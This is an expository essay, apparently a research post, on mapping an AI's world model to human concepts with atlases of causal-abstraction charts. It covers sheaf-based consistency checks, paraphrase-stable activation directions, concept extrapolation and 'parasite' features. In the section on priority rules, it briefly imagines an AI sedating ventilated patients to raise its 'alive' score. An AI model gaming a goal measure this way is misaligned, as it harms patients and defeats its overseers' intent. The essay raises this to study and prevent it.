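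In another test, D'Acunto and colleagues used two two-variable summaries of the same six variables, one a genuine abstraction and the other a linear mixture of all six. The algorithm had no information about how the variables were grouped, so they tried every possible grouping. The distance to the genuine abstraction fell below 0.0001 with the correct grouping, but no grouping brought the distance to the mixture below 0.1.

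The tests of whole networks used 10 models with between 2 and 20 variables, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, with 30 global sections for each arrangement. In a global section, the models share their nonzero eigenvalues, so all 45 pairs passed step 2 and only the search could separate true links from false ones. The algorithm never reported a false link, but only the star and the tree tested this. In the chain, every model is an abstraction of every finer one, so all 45 links are true. The algorithm did miss true links, though fewer with up to 50 starting points than with up to 10.

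The score for recovered maps ignores signs. For a single Gaussian centred at zero, $V$ and $-V$ produce the same distribution, so no method that uses only the distributions can distinguish them. People would have to fix the sign separately, as with the axes from principal component analysis.

### Five trading agents

The application is a simulated trading system with five agents, based on daily US stock returns from July 1926 to October 2025. The data divide the market into either 5 or 10 industries, and the coarsest agent trades only the 5 broad ones. This agent's distribution combines a downturn modelled on 2022 (weight 0.3), a mixed market modelled on 2023 (0.6) and an upturn modelled on 2020 (0.1).

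The algorithm recovered all the links between the agents and matched the three market scenarios correctly, but the weights in its maps were slightly off. To test whether this mattered, D'Acunto and colleagues calculated the best portfolio for each agent under the true maps and under the learned ones. With the true maps, agent 2 spread 35% of its money evenly over one group of three industries and 65% over another group of three. With the learned maps, it divided its money between the groups in about the same proportions but chose only one industry from each. The learned maps preserved the broad groups, but small errors in them determined which industries the agent picked within each group.

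This test is weaker than the use of market data suggests, because D'Acunto and colleagues generated the other four agents' distributions from the coarsest agent's, using the maps that the algorithm then had to find. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a network that fits its assumptions exactly, but not whether the actual returns of ten industries have a good abstraction in terms of five. The construction also gave all industries within a group the same expected return and variance, which is why tiny errors were enough to change the choice between them.

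The framework has further limits for charts of an AI's world model. The learning algorithm handles only linear maps and Gaussian mixtures, and D'Acunto and colleagues say it isn't designed for large numbers of variables or models. It also learns only from undisturbed data, so it can't detect disagreements that appear only under interventions, such as the one between the heartbeat and the EEG.

The framework is also designed for separate agents, each with its own causal model, and has no ground truth to compare those models with. But the charts of a single AI all describe the same fine model, which researchers can run and intervene on to check each chart. Treating the charts as the opinions of separate agents would ignore this evidence.

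### A sheaf over paraphrases

Grant and Wang apply a cellular sheaf to the activations of real language models. They first presented the method at an ICLR 2026 workshop, with results from five models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters, and extended it to nine models in a full paper in October 2026. The nodes of their graph are sentences, and the edges connect paraphrases. The data at a node are the model's activations for that sentence, averaged over its words, at a layer about two thirds through the network. They use a single matrix $P$, fitted to 200 pairs of paraphrases, for every restriction map. $P$ reduces each node's activations to 128 numbers.

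If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the activations of the two sentences in pair $i$, Grant and Wang compute

$$L_P = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(P^{\mathsf T}\Delta_i\big)\big(P^{\mathsf T}\Delta_i\big)^{\mathsf T}.$$

This matrix is different from the sheaf Laplacian $L$, which is built from the maps and used to find consistent values. $L_P$ is built from the values and used to find the directions in which they are consistent. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with paraphrases of one fact at $(1.0, 0.2)$ and $(1.0, 0.8)$ and paraphrases of another at $(0.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.1, 0.3)$. The first coordinate doesn't change between paraphrases, so its eigenvalue is 0. The second changes by 0.6 in both pairs, so its eigenvalue is 0.36.

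In Grant and Wang's experiments, the 20 directions with the smallest eigenvalues form the stable part of the activations, and the 20 with the largest form the phrasing-dependent part. They call these parts $H^0$ and $H^1$, after the sheaf-theoretic terms for global sections and obstructions to gluing. They explain that the name $H^1$ is only a mnemonic, because the pairs form no loops and so there are no such obstructions. The matrix is the covariance of the differences between paraphrases, so this part of the analysis does not require sheaf theory.

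A stable direction isn't necessarily informative, since a coordinate that is the same for every sentence is perfectly stable. Grant and Wang therefore tested whether the stable directions distinguish facts. They fitted the directions on 70% of a set of 500 facts and used the remaining 150 facts for testing. The task was to identify which fact a sentence expresses among facts of the same type, such as the capitals of countries. The workshop version had reported an accuracy of 60 to 68% in its five models. The full paper gives these figures for eight models:

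| Directions used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 stable directions | 81.6% |
| All the activations | 64.5% |
| 20 random directions | 51.2% |
| The 20 directions with the most variance | 30.5% |

So the stable directions carry information about facts, and discarding the rest makes that information easier to use. The choice of $P$ hardly matters, since a random $P$ still gives 74.2%. The paper's main comparison is with LEACE, a method that erases a chosen concept from activations. This comparison is less informative because LEACE removes only one direction here, and its accuracy is identical to that of the untouched activations in all eight models. In five of the eight, methods trained on labelled facts did better than the stable directions.

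Requiring stability across all the paraphrases of a fact at once, rather than pair by pair, raised accuracy by a further 6.5 percentage points on average. Connecting the paraphrases in a ring worked no better than connecting them in a chain. With the same restriction map at every node, the differences along the chain already determine the difference that closes the ring. In a separate experiment, Grant and Wang fitted a different map for each sentence, which makes a mismatch around a loop possible. The mismatches they found were no larger than expected by chance, based on a comparison with shuffled paraphrases.

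The phrasing-dependent directions, the other half of the split, are harder to interpret. Removing them reduced the model's recall of facts to between 0 and 5%, while removing random directions left recall unchanged in the models with 7 billion parameters, so the phrasing-dependent directions evidently represent more than style. The large effects that Grant and Wang report for individual coordinates also call for some caution. They matched each control coordinate to the average variability of the removed ones, but the controls as a group had only 13 to 53% of the removed group's total variability. Part of the difference in effect may therefore come from removing more variation.

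Another experiment tested whether pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction could change its style without losing facts. In Llama 2 7B, a random push preserved 4.2% of the facts, and a push along phrasing-dependent directions preserved 31.0%. The 31.0% figure required a version of $P$ chosen for this model. The standard version preserved 12.1%, slightly less than the 13.7% for an ordinary steering method. The best sheaf-based push was statistically tied with a random one in Mistral 7B and did worse than a random one in Llama 3 8B.

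None of this is a map to human concepts. The only human judgement involved is that two sentences mean the same thing. Nobody has named the stable directions, and there is no coarse model whose predictions could be tested by intervening. But the matrix gives anyone who has such a map a quick way to test it. If a probe scores a concept by taking a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, with weights $w$, then $w^{\mathsf T} L_P\, w$ is the average squared change in its score when someone rewords the sentence. A large value means that the probe responds to wording as well as meaning, but a small value doesn't show that it responds to meaning, since a probe that gives every sentence the same score has a value of zero.

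## Resolving a disagreement

When two charts disagree by more than their tolerances allow and refitting them doesn't help, there are several remedies. Nearly all of them remove the disagreement, but we need evidence from outside the two maps to tell whether they also make the charts more accurate.

### A region that is too wide

In the patient example, the heartbeat map A holds for patients without ventilators, and the EEG map B holds for patients without sedation. Suppose someone draws chart A's region too wide, so that it includes every patient. Chart B still covers only unsedated patients, so the charts now share four states:

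| Brain function $c$ | Ventilator $m$ | Map A (heartbeat) | Map B (EEG) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | dead | dead | no |
| 0 | 1 | **alive** | **dead** | no |
| 1 | 0 | alive | alive | yes |
| 1 | 1 | alive | alive | yes |

The charts clash over the patient in the second row, who is on a ventilator and has no brain function.

We can tell which map is wrong by checking whether the patient recovers, because the coarse model says that a patient recovers if and only if the patient is alive. If we switch on a ventilator for the patient in the first row, map A changes from "dead" to "alive", while map B stays at "dead". The patient doesn't recover, so map A is wrong. If doctors never ventilate someone whose brain has already failed, the records contain no such patient, and we may have to carry out this intervention ourselves.

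Comparing the maps with each other can't show which one is right. If recovery depended on the heartbeat instead of brain function, both maps would return the same values as before, but map A would be right about all four patients and map B would be wrong about the second. A procedure that uses only the maps' values must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more maps doesn't help either. A third map that reads the pulse at the wrist would agree with map A, and the majority would then be wrong about the second patient.

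The recovery test assumes that people accept the rule linking "alive" to recovery. If someone uses "alive" to mean that the heart is beating, map A is right by definition, whatever the outcome.

### What each remedy does to the disputed patient

The obvious remedy is to shrink chart A's region back to patients without ventilators. Only chart B then covers the disputed patient, and it returns "dead". But no chart now covers the two patients who are both sedated and ventilated. We also need to know which chart to shrink, because removing ventilated patients from chart B would also end the disagreement but would leave only chart A's wrong answer.

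An error found where charts overlap may well extend beyond the overlap. Removing only the disputed state from chart A isn't enough, because map A also returns "alive" for a sedated, ventilated patient without brain function. No other chart covers that patient, so comparing charts would never reveal this mistake.

Another option is to split the concept, replacing "alive" with "has a heartbeat" and "has an active EEG". Both maps are then right about the disputed patient, who has a heartbeat and a silent EEG. This is the best remedy if people had been using one word for two things. But everything that mentioned "alive" needs rewriting. The rule about recovery now has to refer to the EEG, and the goal of keeping patients alive is undefined until someone decides which concept it was about. A split is also pointless unless both new concepts are useful. The heartbeat matters a great deal in a real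 hospital, but nothing in the invented model depends on it.

Using a coarser concept that both maps share requires no evidence about which map is right, but here it loses the distinction between living and dead. Map A groups the disputed patient with the two living ones and map B groups the same patient with the dead one, so all four end up in one cell. This approach works better for concepts with several grades. If two maps sort patients into awake, drowsy and unconscious, and disagree only about who is awake and who is drowsy, they still agree about who is unconscious.

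We could instead give chart B priority wherever both charts apply. This gives the correct verdict on the disputed patient, "dead", but leaves chart A's region too wide. If a nurse sedates the patient, chart B no longer applies, and the verdict changes from "dead" to "alive". An AI with the goal of keeping patients alive could therefore improve its score by sedating ventilated patients who have no brain function. Before relying on a priority rule, we should check what happens when an intervention takes a state out of the preferred chart's region.

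Averaging gives the disputed patient a score of ½. This is sensible if the maps measure the same quantity with independent errors of similar size, because averaging then reduces the standard error by about 29%. Here the error is systematic, with map A returning 1 and map B returning 0 for every patient of this kind, so more patients don't bring the average closer to the truth. Diffusion, which averages repeatedly, has the same flaw. An AI that maximises the total score would value two such patients as much as one who will recover. The score of ½ also hides the disagreement, since two maps that each returned an uncertain ½ would have the same average.

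Finally, we can keep both verdicts and mark the state as disputed. This needs no evidence and loses no information, but it postpones the decision. An AI could act on a disputed state whenever the same action is best under both verdicts, and otherwise ask a person. If disputed states are common, the AI will ask too often to be useful. For the patient in the table, marking the state as disputed is reasonable until somebody checks recovery. After that, shrinking chart A is the right remedy.

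### When a disagreement affects a choice

Some disagreements between concepts make no difference to what anyone prefers. Suppose that each chart carries a utility function, $u_1$ on the values of map 1 and $u_2$ on the values of map 2. The charts express the same preferences on their overlap $O$ if

$$u_1\big(\tau_1(s)\big) = u_2\big(\tau_2(s)\big) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } O.$$

This is weaker than agreement between the concepts, because neither map has to translate into the other. Both sides of the equation are functions from states to numbers, and functions into a fixed set of values always glue. If the utilities match on every overlap, they therefore combine into one utility function for the whole atlas, even if the concepts don't combine. (This derivation and the others about utility below follow from the definitions and don't come from a published paper.)

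For example, suppose a patient may be in natural sleep, under light sedation, under deep sedation or in pain. In Chart 1, "asleep" covers natural sleep and light sedation, and "unconscious" covers deep sedation. In Chart 2, "asleep" covers only natural sleep, and "sedated" covers both kinds of sedation. Neither chart translates into the other, because each separates states that the other groups together. But the disagreement is harmless if the only preference is that the patient should not be in pain, because the first three states then have utility 1 in both charts and pain has utility 0.

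The safe preferences are exactly those whose utility is constant on each cell of the two maps' common coarsening. If the equation holds, the shared utility is constant on each cell of map 1 and on each cell of map 2, so it is also constant on each cell of their common coarsening. Conversely, any utility that is constant on those cells can be written in the terms of either chart. In the sleep example, the common coarsening still separates pain from everything else, which is the only distinction the preference depends on. In the misdrawn case, the common coarsening is trivial, so the two charts can agree in utility only if all four patients have the same utility. Anyone who prefers living patients to dead ones therefore has to resolve the disagreement between the charts.

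Even a small difference between concepts can reverse a choice. Suppose an AI compares two plans for 100 unsedated patients and chooses the one that leaves more of them alive.

| | Patients with brain function | Ventilated patients without it | Alive by map A | Alive by map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Plan Y | 89 | 2 | 91 | 89 |

The maps disagree about only 2 of the 200 outcomes, but map A favours plan Y and map B favours plan X.

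Choosing by the wrong map costs one patient here, and in general there is a limit to the loss. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the total utilities that the two charts assign to a plan, and suppose that they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $a$ is the best plan according to chart A and $b$ is the best according to chart B, then

$$V_B(b) - V_B(a) \;\le\; \big(V_A(b) + \varepsilon\big) - \big(V_A(a) - \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon.$$

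For plans X and Y, $\varepsilon$ is 2 patients, so the loss can't exceed 4. But this limit applies only to plans that satisfy the assumption about $\varepsilon$. A third plan might save only 80 patients and put the other 20 on ventilators. Under map A, all 100 would count as alive, so an AI that used it would choose this plan and lose 10 lives as a result.

### Failed gluing as something to investigate

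Mahadevan (2026), in *PROMETHEUS*, describes a research tool that keeps conflicting verdicts instead of forcing them together. It works on documents and not on the inside of an AI, but its problem is similar. A language model extracts causal claims from papers, such as "food limitation reduces thermal tolerance", and the system sorts them into local contexts by topic, species, period or method. Each context gets a table $M_U[h,\tau]$, which scores how strongly the evidence supports outcome $\tau$ after a sequence of events $h$. (Here $\tau$ is an outcome and not an abstraction map.) The system compares two contexts $U$ and $V$ on the set $\Omega$ of table cells that they share:

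$$\Delta(U,V) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(h,\tau)\in\Omega} \lambda_{h,\tau}\,\big|M_U[h,\tau] - M_V[h,\tau]\big|,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is smaller for cells with little evidence. It also records the largest gap, because a small average can hide an important contradiction.

If the gaps are within a tolerance and there is enough evidence, the system merges the cells by a weighted average. It stores incompatible cells with their source passages; they "are not averaged away", as Mahadevan puts it. It then sorts each conflict into one of four types, which call for different remedies. A contradiction means some claim is wrong, and drift means the claims changed over time. Regime dependence means both claims may hold under different conditions, so they need separate regions. Underdetermination means there is too little evidence to decide.

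Mahadevan ran the system on studies of ocean warming, of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and of resveratrol in red wine, with 11 to 13 documents each. It flagged 4 of 198, 4 of 190 and 5 of 226 overlaps as failing to glue. A separate check of whether the tables align found many more failures, with 38, 41 and 49 on the same numbers of comparisons.

The low counts are weak evidence about whether these literatures are consistent. Each comparison is between one context and the entire collection, which includes that context's own documents, and the method also pulls local scores towards the collection's average. Both of these create some agreement automatically. These runs also never compared two local contexts directly.

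The conflicting claims also need checking, because some may differ only in wording or detail. The link between the survival of larvae and the productivity of kelp forests, for example, appears as "affects" in one context and "reduces" in another. Anything that reduces productivity also affects it, so these may be a coarser and a finer description of the same fact. The GLP-1 run lists the drugs' effect on paralytic ileus, a bowel disorder, under three slightly different wordings, two of them in conflict and one successfully merged. A flagged conflict is therefore a reason to read the sources, as Mahadevan intends, but it isn't yet a finding about drugs or kelp.

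Mahadevan also distinguishes internal answers to what-if questions, which use only the extracted claims, from grounded answers, which use outside data or code. For a paper on airborne microplastics, the system used the paper's own data tables to calculate that if coloured particles were white, their warming effect would fall from 0.039 to 0.0037 watts per square metre. The calculation just multiplies a published map by a ratio of two numbers, but that ratio comes from the paper's data rather than from comparing texts. Recovery can ground the choice between maps A and B in the same way. But if we test recovery only by running the AI's world model, we learn which map fits that model, and we still need real patients to find out whether the model is right.

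A follow-up, *Odyssey* (2026), compares the reasons behind claims as well as the claims themselves, including their qualifications and rebuttals. This could catch problems before the verdicts diverge. For example, maps A and B both classify a healthy patient as "alive", but one does so because the heart is beating and the other because the brain is active. This difference predicts their disagreement over ventilated patients.

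### When the vocabulary has to change

Sometimes adjusting the existing charts isn't enough to resolve a disagreement. For example, two sedated, ventilated patients may have the same monitor readings, yet only one recovers. The clearest sign that the vocabulary is too poor is that two states match in every available concept but have different outcomes. Someone then has to add a concept, such as brain function measured in another way.

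Noisy data makes it harder to tell whether a theory needs a correction or a new concept. Olivieri and Hernández, in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, propose a score for deciding this and test it on textbook physics. They call it *transport* when a theory needs only an adjustment to cover a new range of situations, and *extension* when it needs a new law, constraint or basic quantity. For example, the everyday rule for adding velocities, $w = u + v$, works at low speeds but requires extension near the speed of light, where it must be replaced by Einstein's rule, which introduces a speed that nothing exceeds.

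Each test case supplies an old theory, a list of three to five candidates (including the old theory unchanged) and data from four ranges: the old one, the new one, an overlap between them, and a further one held back for checking. The score of a candidate $K$ is

$$\mathrm{Obs}(K) = R_s + R_o + 1.5\,R_t + 1.5\,G + 2\,C + 1.5\,P + 0.25\,\mathrm{Cost}.$$

$R_s$, $R_o$ and $R_t$ are the prediction errors in the old range, the overlap and the new range. $G$ measures how much two fits of the candidate, one to the old range and one to the new range, disagree on the overlap. $C$ penalises broken constraints, such as exceeding the speed of light, and $P$ penalises failing to recover the old theory where it used to work. The penalty for changing the theory is 0 for no change, about 0.5 for an adjustment and about 1.6 for the correct extensions. The method selects the candidate with the lowest score.

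For one of the velocity cases, the old rule scores 3.870, a polynomial correction scores 0.771 and Einstein's rule scores 0.401, where lower is better. Nearly all of that 0.401 is the penalty for extending the vocabulary. Calculating from the published scores and penalties, the polynomial would win if penalties were weighted about two and a half times as heavily. Whether to adopt a new concept therefore depends partly on how reluctant we are to add one, and the data don't determine that.

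The benchmark has 30 cases from six pairs of theories, half of which need an extension. These are the results for the full score and some simpler versions:

| Score | Correct candidate | Correct type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Error in the new range only | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All three errors plus $G$ | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Full score without $G$ | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

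Prediction error alone picks the correct candidate as often as the full score does, but the full score identifies the correct type of change in three more cases. The evidence for the overlap term $G$ is mixed. Adding it to the prediction errors gives the correct type of change in every case, but removing it from the full score gives two more correct candidates and loses only one correct type. Olivieri and Hernández attribute this mainly to noisy cases about gases, where the full score ranks a lightly penalized partial correction above the intended one.

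The test is also much easier than the real problem, because every list already contains the correct answer and people wrote the constraints and set the penalties. An AI whose concepts were no longer adequate would first have to think of the missing concept. The results show that a mechanical score can separate adjustment from extension in small physics problems, but the connection to maps between a neural network and human concepts is only an analogy so far.

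### When people have to decide what a concept means

In physics, an experiment can show that one candidate is better. This may not be possible with human concepts, because the people who use a concept may never have settled how it applies to a new case.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for the general problem that the concepts used to define a goal break down as the model of the world changes. *Concept extrapolation* means extending such a concept safely to the new situation. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer, argues that AI alignment requires this. The problem ranges from recognising a car in an unfamiliar colour, where the answer is obvious, to a complete change of ontology, where it may be very unclear what to do.

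In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a concept may have one successor or several. Energy has a clear successor in relativity, while the old idea of temperature has at least two: the quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the sensation of heat or cold. He adds that even the clear cases in physics may look clear only because scientists have forgotten the alternatives they discarded.

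One of his examples closely resembles the heartbeat and the EEG. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always match, so the reward could refer to either. Once the AI can change the text, the word may no longer match the face. Armstrong proposes that the AI notice this and generate several candidates for what the reward might mean, instead of silently continuing with one.

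There could be many candidates. Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, both 0 or both 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve of either digit would also distinguish the images. Which candidates are worth considering depends on which features stop occurring together in new, unlabelled images. The same applies to splitting a concept in an atlas. "Alive" could be divided in many ways, but because of ventilators and sedatives, the division that matters is between heart and brain.

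Armstrong thinks people have partial preferences about the situations they know or imagine, and that these often conflict when someone tries to extend them. He doesn't think there is a true essence of human value for an AI to find. He concludes that extrapolation can succeed but isn't guaranteed to. He cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, one that went well beyond what its writers intended. He lists several methods an AI might use, including relying heavily on human feedback, but says nobody yet knows which will work best.

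On this view, people sometimes have to decide how to extend a concept. The Harvard committee that proposed a brain-based criterion of death in 1968 can be seen as doing this, since no measurement could have determined what the word "death" should cover.

Such a decision may not reveal what people meant all along. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* considers it plausible that in many cases there is no objectively correct way to extend a concept to unfamiliar situations. If so, asking a person whether a ventilated patient without brain function is alive may only record a new choice. The answer could depend on which cases the person considered earlier, the wording of the question, or which candidates the AI presented. Someone who first thinks about organ donation may answer differently from someone who first thinks about a relative whose chest is still rising and falling.

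The objection seems right for cases like this one, but the decision is still useful. A hospital needs some rule, and one that people chose openly is better than one that a map happened to contain. The decision can't show that either map was right beforehand, though. If people choose the brain criterion and somebody refits map A to match, the maps will agree about every ventilated patient because people made them agree. An atlas should record which of its agreements came from testing and which came from a decision, because people can revise a decision without new evidence about the AI.

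## How much a valid atlas says about the AI

An atlas can pass every consistency check and still reveal almost nothing about the AI if its regions are tiny or its maps are very flexible. Anyone determined to produce a valid atlas can do so by shrinking the regions or making the maps more flexible.

### An atlas for anything

The objection that atlases are trivial has three premises:

1. If a region has one state and the only permitted intervention is doing nothing, any map is valid there as long as its value is a possible state of the coarse model.
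2. Charts whose regions don't overlap can't disagree.
3. There is no limit on the number of charts.

We could give every state its own chart, pick the concept values at random, and still have a valid atlas. Every world model would then have an atlas for every concept, including concepts it doesn't represent.

Requiring the atlas to cover interventions as well as states doesn't solve the problem. It rules out one-state regions, because an intervention that changes the state would lead out of the region. But for any state $s$ and hard intervention $I$, we can take the region $\{s, I(s)\}$ and permit only $I$. Whatever values the map gives these two states, "set the concept to the value at $I(s)$" is a counterpart that satisfies the consistency equation. These regions can overlap, but their maps agree on the overlaps if we take all the values from the same random labelling.

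### One map that fits any algorithm

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument decades ago about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives a version for neural networks that needs only one map. Suppose that the map may first recode each layer's activations with any one-to-one function, however complicated. The paper proves that every algorithm is then an abstraction of every network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

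- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that produce it.
- The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

In effect, the recoding carries out the algorithm itself. Because the activations identify the input, the recoding can compute any variable in the algorithm and store it in its own coordinate, keeping the rest of the information in the spare coordinates. A swap that changes the stored value creates a combination that doesn't occur naturally, and the recoding can map that combination to any activations that produce the required output.

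In experiments, the recoding was a trainable network that can run in reverse. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters were given a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. The recoding matched the intended algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model became good at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer recoding fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. The fit of linear maps roughly followed the model's skill at the task.

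The recoding didn't always succeed. In a smaller network that compares pairs of objects, the recoding never got past about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object. Follow-up tests suggest that the recoding was too small for that algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results on untrained models. It needs this assumption because swapping an input with itself leaves a wrong answer wrong. A perfect score on an untrained network therefore means that the test contained practically no such swaps. Comparing the network's ordinary answers with the coarse model's would expose these untrained networks, but it doesn't help when the network can do the task.

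*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* responds to the theorem by accepting it. On this view, every such network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the recoding gives real control over the network's output. But we usually want to predict what the system will do on new inputs or after more training, not just account for one fixed set of inputs. A map that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions. This seems right for an AI that acts on a preference, since its actions may lead to states that nobody used to fit the map.

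### Restricting the maps

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps, as most researchers do, isn't enough to solve this problem. A language model may represent the gender of a sentence's subject along one direction of its activations and use another direction to control whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no rule that connects the two. But a linear map can combine both directions into one coordinate, so that copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushes the model from "is" towards "are". The model then appears to follow the rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

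Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. It consists of a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two classes, and a steering direction, which changes the output when the activations pass a threshold. They also give a condition under which a suitable linear map exists. Suppose that the classes are at least $D$ apart along the discriminative direction, and that moving an activation past the steering threshold takes a shift of at most $p$. The map then has to stretch distances by a factor of $p/D$. This also stretches the spread within each class, $w$, which has to stay smaller than the distance $g$ between the threshold and the nearest activation:

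$$\frac{p}{D}\,w < g$$

Otherwise a swap within one class could change the output. (The theorem also seems to need the network to follow the rule on ordinary inputs, again because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. Pythia doesn't put plural verbs after "the woman", so the false rule can't pass every swap.)

A more worrying case involves addition in Llama 3.1 8B. One benchmark includes the hypothesis that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, copying this variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that only rotate the activations had failed to find the variable. Sutter and colleagues added a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, and the copying then worked well. But when they removed those two dimensions from the model, its accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after removing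 random dimensions. The model can add almost as well without the supposed carry variable, which is strong evidence of a parasite. It isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also moved activations to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. For both parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up.

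Restricting the maps further helps in some cases. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses linear maps that never lengthen a vector in either direction. For a one-to-one recoding, only rotations and reflections meet this limit, so it would have ruled out the carry parasite. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter assumptions, even rotations can produce parasites.

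The number of charts also needs a limit. Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a combined model by the share of inputs not left to the trivial model, so this measure alone wouldn't penalise giving every input its own cell. Description length is a better guide. Listing a yes-or-no value for each of $n$ states takes $n$ bits. An atlas that takes as many bits to write down, including the borders of its regions, is no better than that list.

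### Counting what overlaps rule out

Counting the possibilities in a small example shows how much overlaps can contribute. The example has eight patients, one for each combination of brain function $c$, sedation $k$ and ventilator $m$. An unspecified yes-or-no concept can label them in $2^8 = 256$ ways. The coarse model has only this one variable, so each intervention has to correspond to doing nothing, setting the concept to "yes" or setting it to "no". Within a chart's region, an intervention must have the same counterpart for every patient.

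If interventions can set $c$ or $k$, only 6 of the 16 labellings of the four patients without ventilators are valid. The concept can be brain function, sedation, the opposite of either, always "yes" or always "no". It can't depend on both variables. If it did, at least one way of setting $c$ would change the concept's value for some patients, and the new value would still depend on sedation. None of the three counterparts has that effect.

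Any other four patients who share the value of one variable also have 6 valid labellings if we permit interventions on the other two variables. We can now add charts one at a time:

| Chart added | Combinations of valid labellings | Combinations that agree on every overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a ventilator | 6 | 6 |
| Patients with a ventilator | 36 | 36 |
| Patients without sedation | 216 | 18 |
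| Patients without brain function | 1,296 | 8 |

The first two charts share no patients, so all 36 combinations pass. The overlaps then reduce the number to 8: brain function, sedation, ventilation, the opposite of each, always "yes" and always "no". A single chart for all eight patients with all the interventions would leave the same eight labellings. (This count is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result.)

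The overlaps don't determine which of the eight means "alive". We need outside evidence for that, such as recovery, which matches only brain function. The test also rejects an ordinary concept, "has a heartbeat". This concept passes in the first two charts but fails among unsedated patients, because removing brain function stops the heart only if there is no ventilator.

Agreement on overlaps is evidence about the network only if we fitted the charts separately. If we cut one flexible map into overlapping pieces, the pieces agree automatically, even if the map has little to do with the network.

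### Interventions not used in fitting

Testing a map on new data is a weak safeguard if the new data is too similar to the data used to fit the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, flexible maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names but failed when none of the names had appeared in training. A useful test therefore has to use data that differs from the fitting data in some way that shouldn't matter if the map is right.

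*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. A variable found with prices in one currency should also work for Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle such changes.

We could fit the charts using interventions that change one variable at a time, then test them on interventions that change several. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends changing several variables at once, because interactions don't show up otherwise. It also recommends giving each concept its own group of fine variables and penalising maps that assume away a causal influence. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it. Removing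 the variable from the network, as in the carry experiment, is also a useful test, because a parasite can control an output without normally helping to produce it.

### One map with a context variable

An atlas has a simpler rival, which is a single global map with an added variable for the context. For each state $s$, choose a chart $K(s)$ whose region contains it, and define

$$\hat\tau(s) = \big(K(s),\ \tau_{K(s)}(s)\big).$$

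The combined models of Pîslar and colleagues work like this, with the input determining the context.

An atlas and a context variable $K$ are equivalent if the concept values have a fixed meaning and the charts agree on every overlap. It then doesn't matter which chart $K$ selects for a shared state, and dropping $K$ gives the same map as gluing the charts. If the labels are free but every loop of translations closes, we can rename the labels chart by chart until they match, and the two approaches are then equivalent as well.

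The context variable is often more convenient because it can be part of the coarse model. If people include "on a ventilator" among their concepts, switching on a ventilator is an ordinary intervention in the coarse model. "Has a heartbeat" becomes a valid concept again, with the rule that the heart beats if there is brain function or a ventilator. In the atlas, by contrast, switching on a ventilator takes the patient out of chart A's region.

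The atlas has an advantage when no global labelling exists, because its translations show that there isn't one. In the ring of three charts, translating "better" all the way around gives "worse". We can still define $\hat\tau$ by assigning states 1 and 2 to chart 1, states 3 and 4 to chart 2, and states 5 and 6 to chart 3, so that every state has exactly one label. But chart 1 also labels state 5 "better", while chart 3 labels it "worse", and assigning state 5 to chart 3 alone hides this. We need the translations to check whether "better" means the same in all three contexts.

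Nobody has yet demonstrated such a loop among maps from a real network to human concepts. For now, the practical reason to keep the overlaps is to check separately fitted charts against each other. This check isn't possible if the states are divided into contexts that don't overlap.

### What the category theory contributes

Most of the arguments about atlases need only functions, counting and linear algebra, not sheaves or categories. Wang writes that the categorical framework "does not provide the proof techniques; it provides the questions", and that it contains more machinery than the proofs use. One technical condition, on how pieces can be joined, matters only for the result on gluing under the cogerm rule, which fails for three regions in a ring.

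However, comparing charts only in pairs would miss the conflict in both Wang's triangle of approximate explanations and the ring of three charts. Both results matter in practice, but we can show the first with plane geometry alone, and the second just by noticing that an odd number of translations reverse the label.

Wang argues that without the language of sheaves, there would be no reason to ask whether local probes fit together, and this claim is still plausible. Pîslar and colleagues, for example, divided the inputs among several causal models but didn't report the results of swaps between the cells. An engineer could have thought of this test without knowing category theory, but the sheaf condition makes it hard to overlook.

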